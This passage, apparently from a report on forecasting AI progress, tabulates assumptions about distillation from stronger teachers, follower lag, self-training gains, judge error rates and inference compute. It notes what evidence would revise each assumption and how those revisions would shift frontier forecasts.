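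| Access to a stronger teacher | Yes for followers, no for the frontier | Effective limits on buying answers, or evidence of an unreleased teacher |
| Followers' lag | 4 months overall, 6–7 months for cyber tasks | A different lag on private tests, or a longer one after access tightens |
| Gain kept from one round to the next (q) | Unknown, so test values such as 0.5 and 0.9 | Scores and compute for three or more rounds |
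| Judge's error rate | One wrong solution in six accepted | Human checks of accepted answers to hard problems |
| Transfer to tasks without exact answers | Small until measured | Gains on private tests unlike the training tasks |
| Inference compute per answer | The amount typical users will have | Scores at several fixed amounts of inference |

A forecast should use its widest ranges for access to a teacher and the value of q. If followers lagged by the same amount after losing access to closed models, distillation would probably explain less of their progress than the catch-up estimates allow. If a laboratory showed steady gains over several rounds, including on tasks it hadn't trained for, forecasts of the frontier should rise even if its recorded training compute hadn't risen.
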